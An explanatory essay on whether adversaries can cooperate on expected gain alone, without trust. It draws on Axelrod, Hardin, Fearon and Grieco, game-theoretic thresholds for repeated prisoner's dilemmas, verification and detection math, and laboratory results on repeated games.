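# Cooperation between adversaries: expected gain versus trust

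## The claim that adversaries can cooperate without trust

Adversaries cooperate when, despite distrust or open conflict, they exchange benefits or limit the harm they do to each other. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals by treaty while each prepared for war with the other. India and Pakistan shared the rivers of the Indus basin under a treaty for sixty-five years and fought several wars in that time. Scholars disagree about whether the parties to such arrangements must trust each other or whether it is enough that each expects to gain.

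Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, thought that promises were unsafe until a powerful authority stood ready to enforce them. According to *Risk and Trust*, he used the word "trust" for the rational confidence in other people's cooperation that such an authority makes possible. David Hume, writing a century later, disagreed about small societies. In *Internet Capital*, the political theorist Russell Hardin (2004) reads Hume as holding that a small group, unlike a large society, can keep order without a government because everyone sees what everyone else does and expects to go on dealing with them. Rival states have no government above them, but they are closer to Hume's small society than to his large one because they are few, watch each other closely and cannot move away.

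### Axelrod's claim and the rival view

The best-known modern statement of this claim is in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984): "The foundation of cooperation is not really trust, but the durability of the relationship." Two parties that expect to meet again can return help for help and harm for harm. Game theorists use the term "shadow of the future" for the weight that later meetings carry in a decision today. If that weight is large enough, each party expects to lose more in future cooperation than it would gain by cheating.

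According to Axelrod, the parties need no altruism, exchange of promises or central authority. They need not even reason well, since a successful habit can spread by imitation or by trial and error. His examples include the tacit truces between enemy trenches in the First World War and the diamond markets, where dealers exchange goods worth millions on a handshake. He applied the lesson to the superpowers too, arguing that once Washington and Moscow knew they would deal with each other indefinitely, the preconditions for cooperation would exist, whether or not their leaders liked each other.

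The claim is that two parties can cooperate durably if each expects to be better off cooperating than not, whatever it thinks of the other's character. An agreement is self-enforcing if every party prefers to keep it at every stage, with no outside enforcer. The claim is conditional, so it does not predict that enemies will cooperate whenever both could gain, and its practical importance depends largely on how often the conditions hold.

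*Cooperation Without Trust?* (Cook, Hardin and Levi, 2005) makes a broader argument about whole societies, that mutually beneficial cooperation can take place without trust because people have other ways to secure it. People in a small community keep agreements for fear of a bad reputation. Business partners trade because the state enforces contracts, and an employer can give an employee great responsibility while monitoring the work. Distrust may even help, since wary people build institutions that limit their risks. The book cites the founders of the United States, whose suspicion of government led them to create checks and balances.

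Enemies cannot use some of these devices. No court enforces a contract between two hostile states, and the two usually share no community. *Whom Can We Trust?* (2009), a later volume from the same research programme, describes the Maghribi merchants of the Middle Ages, who policed long-distance trade with their own rules. Profit gave them the motive, but the rules worked because the merchants shared a written language and because a cheat stood to lose friends and standing as well as income. Adversaries can copy the monitoring and the threat of lost profits, but a government that cheats an enemy seldom loses friends at home.

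The opposing view is that calculating gains is not enough for cooperation. According to a Financial Times review of a book by the economist Samuel Bowles, no contract or market closes every opening for a cheat, so without some background of good will each party is rationally too suspicious to make the first move. The review adds that prices can drive out good will, because an incentive also signals that moral concerns have no place in the matter. James Walker and Elinor Ostrom reach a similar conclusion from experiments on shared resources and public goods. According to the summary of their chapter in *Whom Can We Trust?*, successful and lasting cooperation must rest on both trust and reciprocity. Their subjects were not enemies, which limits how far the finding applies to adversaries. Axelrod, however, says that reciprocity makes trust unnecessary, so the two views cannot be compared until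 "trust" is defined.

### What counts as trust

Trust, in the sense that makes Axelrod's claim interesting, is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one believes it is disposed not to take advantage. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by how people can react when they are let down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of her distinction, someone who trusted can feel betrayed, while someone who only relied can feel no more than disappointed. People who monitor and constrain others may rely on them, but they do not trust them. By this test, a government that sends inspectors to count its rival's missiles is relying on the rival rather than trusting it.

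Hardin (2002) gives a different account of trust in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, which he calls encapsulated interest. I trust you because I think you value our relationship enough to want it to continue, and so have your own reasons to take my interests into account. I need not think you kind or principled. Hardin accepts that people sometimes trust because of another's moral commitment or character, but considers encapsulated interest far more common. He also thinks it would be pointless to speak of trusting someone who obeys us at gunpoint, because there is hardly any risk that they will default.

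Whether Axelrod's diamond dealers trust each other depends on the definition of trust. Axelrod says they can rely on a handshake because they know they will keep meeting, which makes exploiting a colleague unprofitable. He calls this durability and contrasts it with trust. By Hardin's definition, the dealers do trust each other, because each sees that the other wants the dealings to continue. Axelrod and Hardin could agree on every fact about the market and still disagree about whether it runs on trust, so part of the dispute is verbal. Cook and colleagues define trust as Hardin does, so "without trust" has a narrower meaning for them than for Axelrod and excludes parties that cooperate because both value the relationship.

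Social psychology offers clearer terms. *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (Yamagishi and Yamagishi, 1994) uses "assurance" for the perception that a partner's incentives will lead them to cooperate, and "trust" for a bias in how one judges a partner when information is incomplete. In these terms, the dealers have assurance. The Yamagishis assumed that networks of committed relations play a larger part in Japanese society than in American society, and surveyed 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents. The Americans expressed more trust in people in general, and the Japanese saw more use in dealing with others through personal relations. That fits the idea that assurance can substitute for trust, though a survey of attitudes cannot show which of the two sustained any particular bargain. The Yamagishis also point out that assurance ties people to their existing partners,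 which becomes a liability as better opportunities open up elsewhere. This drawback is usually small for adversaries, since they often have no alternative partner, as with Pakistan, which cannot choose another upstream neighbour.

The broadest of these definitions of trust is in *Social Identity, Depersonalized Trust, and Social Cohesion*, where the psychologist Marilynn Brewer counts any decision to cooperate without full knowledge of what others are doing as partly an act of trust. She also treats monitoring and punishment as sources of "institution-based trust". If trust means this, cooperation without it is nearly a contradiction in terms, and Axelrod's claim fails by definition.

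"Confidence" has a similar problem. In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann (2000) says people have confidence when they do not consider alternatives at all, as when they leave the house each morning without a weapon. This differs from a calculated expectation of gain. In *Trust and the Changing Terms of Social Solidarity*, Seligman (2001) draws a distinction closer to the contrast at issue here, saying that people have confidence when they know what to expect and need trust when they do not.

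### What is left once the words are settled

Some of the disagreement remains whichever definition is chosen. The political scientist Woodruff (2008), in a *Book review* of Cook and colleagues' volume, quoted its phrase about a partner who takes one's interests "to heart" and asked, "can incentives truly whisper to the heart?" He contrasted the volume with the work of Michael Taylor, who held that reducing every reasoned decision to a weighing of material incentives leaves out personal and moral commitments. The philosopher Martin Hollis likewise argued for a richer notion of reason, founded on reciprocity and the pursuit of the common good.

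Woodruff's question is a fair objection to the word "trust". It is a weaker objection to the claim that adversaries can cooperate, because enemies who exchange prisoners or share a river do not assume that either cares about the other's interests. The question matters more once the incentive to cooperate has gone. A partner who cooperated only for gain will then stop, while a committed one may continue, and a party that mistook the first for the second will be unprepared when cooperation ends.

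There is some evidence that people can expect reciprocity from a partner without trusting the partner's character. Brewer reports a 2005 experiment by Tanis and Postmes with a trust game, in which one player may send money that the experimenter multiplies, and the other player may send some back. (Brewer calls it a "trust dilemma", a name that other writers give to the stag hunt, described below.) When participants knew only which university their partner came from, 66.7 per cent sent money to a partner from their own university and 41.4 per cent to a partner from another. They expected more reciprocity from partners from their own university but did not rate them as more trustworthy people. When they had personal information about the partner, the gap between universities disappeared, and they went by their judgement of the individual. So people will act on an expectation of reciprocity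 without a view of the partner's character, but they use such a view when they have one. The players were in a laboratory and had no quarrel with each other, so the result may not apply to enemies.

Mignot's *Trust but Verify* reviews *Advances in the Sociology of Trust and Cooperation*, a 2020 collection edited by Buskens, Corten and Snijders, and reports as a recurring theme that repeated dealings can lead to trust as well as cooperation. If two old enemies trust each other after thirty years under a treaty, the treaty may have produced that trust. Their beliefs at the start are better evidence of whether they needed trust to cooperate.

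### Two games

Game theory has a compact way to write down what each side stands to gain. In the simplest games, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. To defect is to withhold cooperation or break an understanding. The numbers below are the payoffs to "you"; the other player's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

| You | The other player | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
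|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperates | 3 | 4 |
| Defect | Cooperates | 5 | 3 |
| Defect | Defects | 1 | 2 |
| Cooperate | Defects | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners must each decide whether to inform on the other (defect) or stay silent (cooperate). With Axelrod's payoffs, if the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, and the other player reasons the same way, so both get 1 when they could have had 3. In a single round, learning that the other player plans to cooperate makes defecting more attractive.

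In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch hares alone. A hunter who goes for the stag gets 4 if the other does too, and nothing otherwise. A hunter who chases hares gets 3 if the other goes for the stag and 2 if the other also chases hares. Neither wants to exploit the other, but both may still chase hares because each fears the other will give up on the stag. With these payoffs, the stag is the better bet only if the other hunter is more than two-thirds likely to go for it.

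Adversaries often do not know which of the two games the other side is playing. From outside, a government that prefers mutual restraint looks much like one that is waiting to cheat. Payoffs also do not show the reason for a preference. A ruler may decline to exploit a rival because the profit is too small or because he thinks it wrong, and either reason lowers his payoff for exploiting.

### Three grades of reliance

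It helps to sort cooperation by how much each party has to count on the other.

The least demanding grade is reliance on one's own payoff, where a party does better by cooperating whatever the other party does. Neither game in the table has this form. Axelrod opens with two countries that tax each other's exports, and assumes that a country that drops its barriers alone will be worse off. Standard trade theory holds that cheap imports benefit a small economy even when its partner keeps its own barriers up. If this is right, that economy can open its market without any belief about its partner.

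The next case is reliance on the other's incentives, where I gain from cooperating because your incentives lead you to cooperate. This covers the threat of retaliation, an inspection regime with penalties, and Hardin's encapsulated interest, along with his man at gunpoint. Luhmann observes that one can use other people's interests, since they are "reliable precisely because they are interests". But I can rely on them only as far as I have read them correctly. I don't have to think well of you, but I do have to believe that you see your own advantage much as I see it, that you expect our dealings to go on, and that you can make your own soldiers or officials comply.

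The most demanding grade is reliance on the other's character, where I gain from cooperating only if your character keeps you from cheating. Parties reach this grade when a breach would go unseen, or when a single breach would gain the cheater more than they could later lose. Hardin asks to whom you would sell your house for monthly payments over twenty years, on a contract that no court would enforce. An ongoing relationship can secure small exchanges, but it becomes less adequate as the value of each exchange rises.

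Relying on payoffs or incentives is a form of confidence in one's own gains, while trust in the strict sense begins when one side relies on the other's character. What an arrangement relies on can also change while its text stays the same. For example, an arms agreement that relies on incentives while inspectors are at work comes to depend on the other side's character if the inspectors have to leave.

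Four questions show which grade of reliance a particular case of cooperation involved. What did each side gain, and would it have gained the same if the other had cheated? What could each side observe, since neither could respond to a breach it had not noticed? What did each have to believe about the other, and was that belief about the other's interests or its good will? Why did the cooperation last or end? The case supports Axelrod if cooperation stopped when the gains ran out and neither side's opinion of the other had changed. It supports the rival view if cooperation broke down while both sides still stood to gain and could still see what the other was doing.

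## When expected gain is enough: the conditions

Axelrod's claim depends on how much the parties care about later rounds. Game theorists measure this with the discount factor, δ (delta), which is the weight of a payoff one round from now compared with the same payoff today. If δ is 0.9, 3 points next round are worth 2.7 now, and 3 points in the round after that are worth 2.43. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that there will be no next round, so a government that expects to fall within months has a low δ even if its ministers are patient.

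The four payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table have letters too: T for the temptation to defect against a cooperator (5), R for the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S for the sucker's payoff (0).

### How much the future must count

Suppose each side cooperates until the other defects once, and then defects for ever. This strategy is known as permanent retaliation, or the grim trigger. While it holds, each side earns R in every round, a stream worth R/(1 − δ) today. A side that defects takes T at once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

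R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), or, rearranged, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from cheating, and the bottom is the drop from the temptation payoff to the punishment payoff that follows. With the payoffs here the fraction is 2/4, so δ must be at least 0.5. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and cheating 14. At δ = 0.5 both are worth 6, and below that cheating is worth more.

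This condition is fairly easy to meet, since perfectly patient parties need only an even chance of meeting again after each round. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, notes that permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation in less favourable circumstances than any other strategy. A cheat who is not deterred by the threat of losing all future cooperation will not be deterred by a milder one.

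He nevertheless thinks permanent retaliation is a bad strategy. In the early 1980s he ran two tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated dilemma against each other, and it came seventh of 14 entries in one and 52nd of 62 in the other. Some opposing programs were written to defect occasionally to test whether they would be punished. One such defection ended cooperation for the rest of the game, and both programs then scored badly. A government, unlike a program in the tournaments, can announce its threat in advance, but that would not prevent it from retaliating after a false alarm.

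The winner of both tournaments was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Because it punishes each defection only once, a cheat can exploit it by alternately defecting and cooperating. The cheat then earns T, S, T, S and so on, worth (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation is worth at least as much only if δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 here. At δ = 0.6, alternating is worth about 7.8 points and cooperating 7.5, so tit for tat would fail to deter a cheat even though permanent retaliation would succeed. Axelrod proves that, in general, tit for tat deters cheating only if δ is at least the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S).

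Under tit for tat, if one side wrongly believes that the other has defected, its retaliation provokes retaliation in return, and the two can go on punishing each other indefinitely. Axelrod suggests making each retaliation only nine-tenths as severe as the defection it answers, so that such feuds die out. Tit for tat won again when he reran the first tournament with a 1 per cent chance that a player would misread the other's last move.

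### Slow and uncertain detection

All of this assumes that each side sees the other's move before making its next one. A round is therefore the time a player needs to notice a change and respond, which Axelrod puts at perhaps a yearly budget cycle in an arms race and a week in a price war.

If cheating comes to light only after k rounds, the cheat collects T for k rounds and P after that. The condition becomes

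δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs used here, δ to the power k must be at least 0.5. A delay of three rounds raises the required δ from 0.5 to about 0.79, and a delay of ten rounds to about 0.93.

Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) derives the same condition for continuous time. In the notation used here, the yearly discount rate times the detection lag in years must not exceed the natural logarithm of (T − P)/(T − R), which is about 0.69. A government that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year would keep an agreement even if its cheating could go unseen for almost seven years. At 50 per cent a year, the limit is about seventeen months.

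Seven years is far too long to allow for detecting cheating on weapons. The calculation holds only if discovery returns both sides to an ordinary standoff, as if the cheating had changed nothing. But a secret weapons programme produces weapons that remain after it is discovered. Axelrod therefore says that an arms control agreement is stable only if violations can be detected before they accumulate so far that the victim's retaliation no longer deters. Arms control specialists use "breakout" for a departure from an agreement, often secret at first, that is meant to gain a lead before the other side can respond. The victim's response window is the time before that lead becomes decisive. Verification, in which each side checks the other's conduct, has to work within that window, however patient the parties are.

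Detection can also be uncertain. Let q be the chance that the other side catches a cheat in the round when it happens, and suppose that a cheat who escapes leaves no trace. Cheating once gains T − R. If the other side catches it, the cheat loses R − P in every later round, a loss worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Cheating does not pay if

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/(δ(R − P)).

At δ = 0.9, inspectors need to catch only about 11 per cent of violations to deter cheating, because a cheat who is caught loses the whole relationship.

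The result holds only if there are no false alarms. Suppose each round carries a 5 per cent chance that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated and retaliates permanently. Cooperation then lasts twenty rounds on average, and at δ = 0.9 its value falls from 30 points to about 24. A cheat has less to lose, so the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 11 to about 21 per cent. Inspectors who raise the alarm at every ambiguous sign may therefore weaken the agreement, even if they catch more cheats.

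### Where belief comes back in

These thresholds show when a side should keep cooperating, provided that the other side is also cooperating and will retaliate if cheated. They do not show whether the other side will cooperate. Axelrod proves that constant defection is stable at every value of δ, because nobody gains by cooperating with a partner who always defects. Two enemies who have a long future together and can monitor each other closely by satellite can therefore stay in conflict permanently, even though each is responding sensibly to the other.

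A player in the stag hunt, who had to be two-thirds sure of the other, faces the same difficulty in a single round. Repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game of that kind. Take δ = 0.75 and let each side choose once, at the start, between permanent retaliation and constant defection. If both choose permanent retaliation, each gets 12 points. If both defect throughout, each gets 4. When they choose differently, the defector gets 8 (5 at once and then 1 a round) and the other side gets 3. Let p be the probability that the other side has chosen permanent retaliation. Choosing it too is the better bet if

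12p + 3(1 − p) ≥ 8p + 4(1 − p),

which gives p ≥ 0.2. A belief of 20 per cent is enough because a wrong guess costs 1 point and a right one gains 4.

The next table gives the requirements at several values of δ, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the threat of permanent retaliation. Each column covers one problem alone, so the figures for delay, for example, apply when detection is late but certain.

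| δ | Longest delay before detection, in rounds | Lowest chance of detection in each round | Lowest probability that the other side reciprocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 33% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 6 | 11% | 6% |
| 0.99 | 68 | 1% | 0.5% |

With a long future, a party needs less confidence in the other side, but it still needs some. It must rely on the other side's incentives, which is the middle of the three grades described earlier. This includes believing that the other side can see the party's moves well enough to know that the party has cooperated. The percentages were calculated for players with only two strategies and would change if the players had others.

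Axelrod explains how cooperation could start among players who always defect. At δ = 0.9, newcomers who play tit for tat do better than the defectors around them even when only about 5 per cent of the newcomers' dealings are with each other. This is less help to a pair of enemies, because each has only one partner and cannot offset losses to a hostile partner by cooperating with others.

A party can decide to cooperate without any belief about the other only if R is at least T and S is at least P. With the payoffs above, a penalty of more than 2 points on every defection would meet both conditions. Axelrod points out that much smaller changes can be enough when the game repeats. For example, a penalty of 1 point lowers the threshold for permanent retaliation from 0.5 to 0.25.

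Enemies have no court to impose the penalty, but one of them can hand over something valuable that it will lose if it cheats. Game theorists call this a hostage, even when it is money. Axelrod summarises work by the sociologists Werner Raub and Jeroen Weesie, who find that a voluntary hostage helps in three ways: cheating becomes less tempting, the victim loses less if it happens, and the other side learns something about the party offering the hostage. However, the giver now has to believe that the holder will return it.

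### Breaking an exchange into steps

Parties can also reduce what they have at stake at any one time. Suppose two hostile towns agree to swap grain for salt. Each shipment is worth 100 to the town that receives it and costs the sender 40, so an honest swap leaves each town 60 better off. A town that receives a shipment and sends nothing gains 100, which is 40 more than it would gain by being honest, and the other town loses 40. If each town expects to gain only 10 from later dealings, the prospect of losing them is not enough to deter cheating.

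The towns could instead exchange a tenth at a time, each sending the next part only if the last one arrived. Cheating on any part then gains 10 instead of 6, an extra 4, and the victim loses 4. The cheat gives up the remaining parts and the later dealings worth 10. Those later dealings were too small to prevent cheating on a single large swap, but they outweigh the extra 4 even on the tenth part, when no other parts remain to be lost.

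The smaller steps help only if each town can inspect a part before sending the next. If the towns open the crates only at the end, a cheat can ship sand ten times and save the full 40. Likewise, a discount factor δ of 0.4 a year is too low to sustain a yearly exchange with the standard payoffs, but it equals about 0.93 a month, which is ample for monthly exchanges a twelfth of the size. If the towns can still detect cheating only once a year, the delay is twelve rounds, and the discount factor over that delay is 0.93 to the twelfth power, or about 0.4 again.

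Axelrod gives the example of Israel's withdrawal from the Sinai after the 1973 war. Henry Kissinger, then the American secretary of state, arranged for it to happen in stages, each coordinated with Egyptian moves towards normal relations. Some things cannot be divided into stages. Fearon observes that in a civil war, the faction that gains control of the state may be able to eliminate its opponents or weaken them permanently with a single defection. A settlement that gives one faction the army therefore cannot rely on the other's power to retaliate later.

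### When the end is in sight

The grain and salt example works only if the towns might trade again after the tenth part. Otherwise, each town would cheat on the tenth part because it would have no future trade to lose. Knowing this, neither would have a reason to be honest on the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier part, back to the first. Axelrod accepts this argument for any game whose length the players know, which would mean that any agreement with an expiry date fails on its first day.

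He replies that players seldom know which meeting will be their last. Fearon adds that even when there is a fixed end, a small change in the assumptions can make the argument fail. For instance, it can fail if the end date is not common knowledge. A date is common knowledge when each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

The objection has more force when the end is uncertain but close, because a growing chance of termination lowers δ. If impatience alone would put δ at 0.9, permanent retaliation still works as long as the chance that the relationship ends before the next round is no more than about 44 per cent. Above that, both sides do better by cheating, even though neither has changed its opinion of the other. A party that looks weak can therefore lose the cooperation of others before it has broken any promise. Axelrod cites Caesar's explanation that Pompey's allies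 deserted him because they thought his prospects hopeless. He also describes manufacturers close to bankruptcy, whose best customers begin to find defects in the goods and refuse to pay.

### Rivals who compare their gains

The calculations so far also assume that each side cares only about its own payoff. Realist scholars of international relations doubt that states do. They argue that a state without a protector has to consider who will gain more, because its rival may turn an advantage into power. Joseph Grieco's 1988 article *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* made this concern with relative gains central to the debate.

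If states care only about the difference between their payoffs, he is right. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both count as zero, and a state can come out ahead only by defecting against a cooperator. Axelrod accepts that such a game is zero-sum and that constant defection is the best strategy at any δ. He advises players not to be envious, and notes that tit for tat won his tournaments even though it never outscored an opponent in a game. But it won on its total score across many opponents, which offers little reassurance to a state with one dangerous rival.

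Cooperation is also possible, though harder, when each rival cares partly about its own payoff and partly about how that compares with the other's. If each subtracts a fraction λ (lambda) of the other's payoff from its own, the threshold for permanent retaliation becomes (2 + 3λ)/(4 + λ). It is 0.5 when λ is zero, about 0.65 when λ is a quarter and about 0.78 when λ is a half. It reaches 1, where cooperation becomes impossible, only when λ is one, meaning that a rival's gain hurts as much as one's own gain helps.

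Critics of Grieco ask why states should care about relative gains at all. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, notes that earlier work traced the dispute to different assumptions about what states want, and restates the problem using a simple game. The political scientist Duncan Snidal asked why rivals could not divide the gains in a way that kept the balance between them unchanged. According to Fearon, Grieco answered that real states sometimes do receive unequal gains, and that it is implausible to expect them to settle the matter routinely by bargaining.

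Fearon thinks the evidence for Grieco's view is weak. Grieco and Michael Mastanduno studied trade disputes involving the United States, Europe and Japan, and showed that governments bargained hard for advantage. But a government may bargain hard only because it wants a larger share. Confirming the relative-gains argument would require a case in which leaders refused a profitable deal because they feared the partner would later use its gains to threaten or extort. Fearon finds little sign of this in the trade cases. The trade cases are also a poor test for armed enemies, who have better reasons for that fear.

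Sometimes the distinction hardly applies. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) discusses an accommodation between India and China that left China with what it already had and India with less than it wanted. Dividing a fixed good always leaves one side with more at the other's expense. The goodwill that followed did not change this, and the accommodation went ahead despite India's relative loss.

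### Promises that a shift in power undoes

Fearon restates the fear of relative gains as a commitment problem, in which a party cannot make a believable promise today because it will have reason to break it later. If cooperation makes one side much stronger, the other's threat to retaliate loses its force. With the same payoffs as before, retaliation leaves each side with P, which is 1. If one side grows so strong that open conflict would give it 2, the δ it needs to keep cooperating rises from 0.5 to 2/3. If conflict would give it 2.5, it needs a δ of 0.8, and if conflict would give it 3, as much as cooperation, no δ below 1 is high enough.

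The weaker side can foresee this. Suppose it will receive 3 points this round if it cooperates and nothing afterwards, because its partner will then be strong enough to take everything. If it refuses, the present standoff continues and it receives 1 point every round. Refusing is worth 1/(1 − δ), which is more than 3 whenever δ is above 2/3. Here a long future is a reason not to cooperate, since a patient government gives more weight to the years in which its partner could take everything.

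This is the strongest objection to the claim that expected gain is enough. The stronger party may sincerely intend to keep its word, and both parties may be better off if it does. But its incentives will favour extortion once the balance of power has shifted, so the weaker party cannot infer from them that it will keep its word and would have to trust it in the strict sense.

Fearon argues that the problem blocks cooperation only if the parties also cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves their present bargaining power. If they can, for instance by giving a larger share to the side that would otherwise fall behind, retaliation remains effective. He allows that very cautious states might still refuse if they could not predict how an agreement would affect their relative strength. Cooperating in small steps also helps, provided the weaker side can stop before the balance has shifted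 too far.

### Bargaining over the terms

Fearon's main argument is about a stage that the repeated prisoner's dilemma leaves out. Two states have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and there are nearly always several that both would prefer to none. His model therefore has two phases. In the bargaining phase, each state holds out for the deal it prefers, while both suffer from having no agreement, until one gives way. In the enforcement phase, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen terms.

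A long future makes an agreement easier to enforce, but it can also delay the agreement, because a better deal is worth more when it will last for decades and a patient state loses little by waiting another year. In Fearon's numerical example, the better deal's gain over having no agreement is 20 per cent larger than the worse deal's, and leaders discount the future at 10 per cent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, the two sides reach agreement within a year 63 per cent of the time, and the average delay is one year. If leaders discounted at 5 per cent instead, the average delay would be two years, and at 2 per cent it would be five.

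The terms of a deal also affect how well the parties can enforce it. In the standard dilemma, each side gets 3 points from cooperation. If a lopsided deal gives one side 4 and the other 2, the less favoured side needs a δ of 0.75 to keep the deal, instead of 0.5. The side that conflict would hurt more will accept worse terms. If conflict left the less favoured side with −1 instead of 1, a δ of 0.5 would again be enough for it to keep the deal.

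Fearon offers the early Cold War as evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union expected to face each other for a long time, yet they continued a costly arms race through the 1950s. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote in a June 1955 memorandum that the Soviet bloc economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He concluded that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. Fearon reads this as holding out for better terms. He accepts that poor monitoring was also an obstacle, so the case does not isolate the effect of a long future. He also cites the Kuril Islands dispute, in which Russia and Japan have both given up trade and investment for decades.

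The result depends on how the parties bargain. Fearon's model allows only two possible deals, and he acknowledges that if the sides could make any offer and each knew how badly the other needed a deal, standard models predict immediate agreement. When each is unsure of the other's need, delay can return, because holding out shows that a side can wait. Deadlines sometimes break the stalemate. In the Kennedy Round of world trade talks, governments made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' legal authority ran out. In talks among many countries, the fear that others will make a deal without them also pushes governments to settle, but two adversaries who can deal only with each other don't face this pressure.

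The two phases together make historical agreements harder to use as evidence. Leaders who think they could not enforce any deal have no reason to negotiate seriously, so the talks historians can study come mostly from cases where enforcement looked possible. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, whom Fearon cites, similarly argue that when governments sign treaties, they choose commitments only as deep as they expect to be able to enforce. A good record of compliance may therefore mean either that incentives work well or that the parties promised little they were tempted to break.

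## Laboratory games between anonymous strangers

In a laboratory, experimenters can decide what two players stand to gain, how likely they are to meet again and what each sees of the other's actions. They can also keep the players anonymous, so that neither has grounds for judging the other's character. If people still cooperate, and cooperate more when they stand to gain more from it, expected gain can explain much of their behaviour. However, the players are strangers rather than enemies, and start with no grievance against each other.

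Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, ran a test of this kind with 266 undergraduates at New York University. The students played the repeated prisoner's dilemma on computers for points worth 0.6 cents each. After every round, the computer continued the game with a fixed probability that the students knew. For a player who wants only to earn money, this probability is equivalent to δ. When a game ended, each student got a new partner at random and started again. Sessions lasted between 23 and 77 games.

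A student who defected against a cooperator received 50 points, and the cooperator received 12. If both defected, each received 25. The reward for mutual cooperation, R, was 32, 40 or 48 points, and δ was 0.5 or 0.75, which made six versions of the game. Each student played only one version. The table compares the requirements from the previous section's formulas with what the students did in the first round of their games.

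| δ | R | Lowest δ at which cooperation can last | Lowest probability that the partner reciprocates | Cooperated in first game | Cooperated, average of all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.72 | No probability is enough | 34% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.08 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.72 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
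| 0.75 | 48 | 0.08 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

The students paid little attention to δ in their first game, but more as they gained experience. In the version where δ was too low for cooperation to last, 29 per cent cooperated in the first round of the early games, but fewer than 6 per cent did so after about 110 rounds of play. In the version most favourable to cooperation, all three groups of students reached high levels of cooperation.

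### Why a long enough future is not enough

The other five versions met the basic condition for lasting cooperation. In two of them, students still cooperated in the first round only 19 and 26 per cent of the time. δ may have been too close to the minimum, or students may have doubted their partners.

Two versions in the table separate these explanations. With δ at 0.5 and R at 48, δ is 0.42 above the minimum, and students cooperated 39 per cent of the time. With δ at 0.75 and R at 40, the margin is only 0.35, yet they cooperated 61 per cent of the time. This difference fits the required belief, which was lower in the second version (27 per cent) than in the first (38 per cent).

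Economists call cooperation "risk dominant" when it is the better bet against a partner who is as likely to defect as to reciprocate. Cooperating is then worthwhile even for a player who puts the chance of reciprocation somewhat below 50 per cent. In the versions of the game that met this test, opening cooperation rose from 47 to 71 per cent as students gained experience. It fell from 31 to 22 per cent in versions where the future was long enough to support cooperation but players had to put that chance above 50 per cent. However, in three of the nine sessions that met the test, cooperation was lower in the last game than in the first.

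The pattern appears at more than one university. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled the raw data of 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, for their survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2018. By the seventh game, 49 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first round in games where cooperation could last, compared with 14 per cent in games where it could not. The 49 per cent figure averages very high and very low rates.

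Much of that spread comes from the sucker's payoff, S, which does not appear in the basic condition. In one experiment in the survey, a player whose partner cheated lost eight times as much as mutual cooperation would have gained. Although δ was 0.75, well above the minimum of 0.5, a player had to be 80 per cent sure the partner would cooperate before cooperating made sense, and very few cooperated. In another experiment, a cheated player lost only a third of what mutual cooperation would have gained, and δ was 0.875. There, a player needed to be only about 5 per cent sure, and 86 per cent cooperated. For adversaries, S may matter more than δ, because a side can lose far more from an enemy's breach than it would gain from the enemy's cooperation.

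The experimenters worked out these beliefs from the payoffs rather than asking the students. There is indirect evidence that beliefs guided the choices. Across the survey's data, subjects were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though they were almost always facing somebody new. They seem to have treated each partner's behavior as evidence of how others in the room would play.

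### Whether the cooperators were trusting people

Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey found no robust sign that generous or trusting people cooperate more in games where cooperation can last. Such people would be expected to cooperate more if cooperation depended on good will. Davis and colleagues (2016) found no correlation between subjects' behaviour in a trust game and their behaviour in the repeated dilemma. Dreber and colleagues (2014) used a dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to give a stranger, and found that giving predicted cooperation only in repeated games where the incentives could not sustain it. Dreber and colleagues also asked subjects why they had cooperated, and most said their main reason was to earn the most points in the long run.

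Reuben and Suetens (2012), in an experiment the survey also describes, let players choose one move in case the current round was the last and another in case the game went on. Players were more likely to defect in the last round, and few cooperated then even when they knew their partner was cooperating. This is close to the test set out at the start, because cooperation mostly stopped when it had no future value, although the partner had given players no reason to trust them less.

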